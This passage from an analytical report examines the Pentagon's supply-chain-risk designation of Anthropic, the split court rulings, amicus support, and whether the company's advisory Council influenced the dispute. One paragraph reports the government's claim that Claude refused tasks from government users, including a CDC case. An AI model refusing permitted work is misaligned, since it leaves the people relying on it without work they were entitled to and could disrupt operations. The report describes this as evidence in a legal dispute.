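| Hegseth's announcement the same day | Any company doing business with the military | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under section 3252 | The Pentagon's national security systems | Lin struck it down |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | Claude in Pentagon systems, including through contractors | The D.C. Circuit panel upheld it |

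The judges applied different laws, but they also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. Michael's memo was good evidence for this, since he listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. The appeals panel found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department thought essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

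Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to answer the accusations before the government acted, but the appeals panel thought the company had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. The docket shows that the Pentagon reconsidered its decision and that Anthropic had received the result by early June, which may have made the process look fairer to the appeals judges.

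The technical evidence favours Lin on whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Nobody disputed that the company can't see, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new model before anyone uses it. By the summer, the government's lawyers had stopped relying on the argument about remote interference and were arguing that Anthropic might supply a future version with hidden faults, which any other AI company might also do.

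The appeals panel had a better technical argument, that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. A refusal at the wrong moment could hurt a military operation even if nobody at Anthropic intended harm. But the government's main example before Lin was weak. It involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

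The party of the president who appointed each judge does not fully explain the split. Joe Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who formed the majority on the panel, but Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, is also a Republican appointee.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, including by the full court. Former defense secretary and CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. A news search found no decision by early December.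 Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems even though Anthropic won the other case.

### What Council members did

Amodei did most of the negotiating himself. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, joined him at the meeting with Hegseth, and the company's chief science officer and its head of public sector explained the technology to the court. Lin's 59-page order doesn't identify any Council member as taking part. This is only modest evidence that they weren't involved, because court records rarely show who helped word an email.

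Other former officials quickly came to Anthropic's defence. Three days after the company sued, a group of former service secretaries (the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force) and retired senior officers asked to file a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit. A group of former senior national security officials did the same four days later, and Panetta and the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, filed a joint brief in April. Anthropic also drew support from 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google who wrote in a personal capacity. The docket shows only one brief supporting the Pentagon, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.

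No Council member ran a military service or retired as a general or admiral, so the group of service secretaries and officers probably included none of them. The description "former senior national security officials" would fit David Cohen, Christopher Fonzone, Hruby and several others, but the docket lists that group under its collective name, and it is not established whether any of them signed. A Council member's signature should carry somewhat less weight, because that person advises the company the brief supports. Court rules require such briefs to disclose whether a party helped write or pay for them, but that disclosure would not necessarily reveal that a signatory advises a party.

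The clearest public link between the Council and the dispute is indirect. Paul Scharre, who works under Richard Fontaine at the Center for a New American Security, criticised the designation in March. It is unclear whether Fontaine, Roy Blunt, Cohen, Fonzone, Gordon-Hagerty, Josh Hodges, Hruby, Mike Kuiken, Dave Luber, Patrick Shanahan or Jon Tester spoke publicly about the dispute. It is also unclear whether anyone left the Council because of it.

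By February 2026, every council member except Luber and perhaps Fontaine could lawfully have called Hegseth on Anthropic's behalf. They could also have advised Amodei on what to say or written newspaper articles under their own names.

### A meeting without an agreement

The break appears to count against the access reading more than it does. Anthropic had eleven well-connected advisers and still received a punishment that Congress had designed with foreign saboteurs in mind, but it did not lack access. Its chief executive corresponded with an under secretary for three months and then put his case to the defense secretary in person. Hegseth listened, called the concerns understandable and rejected them. A former official who could arrange another meeting would have added very little.

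Anthropic needed to influence people who had already decided what they wanted, and the Council was poorly suited to that because its ties were mostly to earlier office-holders. The studies of lobbyists found that a contact is worth much less after leaving office. A call from one of Biden's former officials might even have confirmed Hegseth's suspicions about the company.

Congress is a fairer test of the council's access, since four council members became known for their work there. Before using section 3252, the defense secretary must tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they wouldn't work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that left this out. Lin's order indicates that Congress didn't ask for more.

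A former senator could have called the committee chairs, pointed out the missing explanation, and suggested that they demand it. Blunt was free to do this for Anthropic, but Tester couldn't lobby Congress until January 2027. The committees' silence is therefore some evidence against the Council having given Anthropic strong access to Congress. But private calls may well have taken place without leaving a trace, and Republicans controlled both houses, so their committee chairs had little reason to confront Trump over a company he had just called "radical left".

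The relationship improved later, but through other people. Curi reported that personality clashes under Amodei's leadership had made the fight worse, and that Anthropic had given co-founder Tom Brown a growing role in dealing with the White House. The company was also hiring lobbyists and senior staff with government experience. Mythos probably helped most, because it gave agencies something they badly wanted. Luber's old agency was among its early users, but it would have wanted such a model even without an introduction.

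Nobody outside the talks knows how they would have gone without the Council. Michael thought a deal was close even after Hegseth had signed the designation, and quiet advice from former officials could have helped keep the two sides talking. The dispute also can't show whether the Council would protect Anthropic if the White House changed parties, because the same party held it throughout.

### Signs of advice in the terms

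The evidence fits the expert-advice reading a little better, but it is ambiguous. By January 2026, the usage policy for companies supplying Claude to the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. That seems to go further than the exceptions of June 2024, which kept a ban on malicious cyber operations. Luber, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, would have been an obvious person to ask about the limits of lawful military hacking. But Anthropic may have loosened the policy before it formed the Council. If members did help, they helped expand the military's use of Claude rather than restrict it, though that may have been sensible.

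Amodei's argument about surveillance resembles what a lawyer like Fonzone might say, because it rests on the gap between what the law forbids and what AI makes possible. But the limit on surveillance predates the Council, so members could at most have helped Anthropic explain it. On autonomous weapons, Amodei relied on what Anthropic knew about Claude's abilities and failures, and told Michael that the company wasn't second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. Anthropic's own engineers probably supplied the argument about Claude's abilities and failures.

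One of Anthropic's proposals suggests that it either didn't get good advice or didn't take it. According to a sworn statement by Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it could seek an exception to a red line by calling the company in real time. For a commander, this would mean phoning a company in San Francisco for permission during an operation, though Anthropic may have meant the proposal as flexibility. Michael later described the proposal as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and used it to justify the designation.

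Shanahan, who had run the Pentagon, would surely have seen the problem at once. Michael's account may be unfair, since he gave it while defending the designation in court, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael described the offer accurately, the Council's knowledge of the Pentagon didn't inform the negotiation when Anthropic most needed it.

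A smaller mistake had a similar result. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. The record doesn't show why the executive asked, and he or she may only have wanted to know whether Claude could do the work. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but Michael still cited the episode as a sign of hostility. Cohen could have warned Anthropic's staff how such a question sounds to people running a secret operation.

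It is also possible that members gave clear advice and Amodei rejected it. Several of them spent their careers in institutions that expect suppliers to leave decisions about force to the government, and they might have urged him to accept the Pentagon's clause. In that case, his refusal would show that Anthropic's leaders were willing to overrule their advisers. The public record does not show whether members advised him to sign, advised him to refuse, or were not consulted.

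### The price of refusing

Anthropic's refusal is hard to reconcile with the most cynical view of the Council, that it existed to win favour for the company. A company that cared only about favour would have accepted the clause. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic told the court that the full penalties could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the government's actions.

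A company can want access to government and still refuse to sell it some things, so the refusal doesn't show that access was unimportant to Anthropic. Refusing may also have had commercial benefits, such as keeping employees who would have left over autonomous weapons. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing. Lin gave this little weight because her order had suspended most of the penalties in March.

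Anthropic was still warning investors about the dispute when its prospectus became public on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing says the company could suffer "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. Customers might delay buying Claude, decide against it, or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Nolan also highlighted nationalisation and Amodei's personal reputation as risks.

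Prospectuses list almost every risk a lawyer can think of, because investors can sue over one that a company left out. Nationalisation may therefore be quite unlikely, even though it appears in Anthropic's roughly 94 pages of risks. The warning about customers is more concrete. A bank deciding whether to build its software around Claude has to consider that a president once ordered the whole government to drop it in an afternoon. A former senator's reputation won't do much to reassure the bank's lawyers about that.
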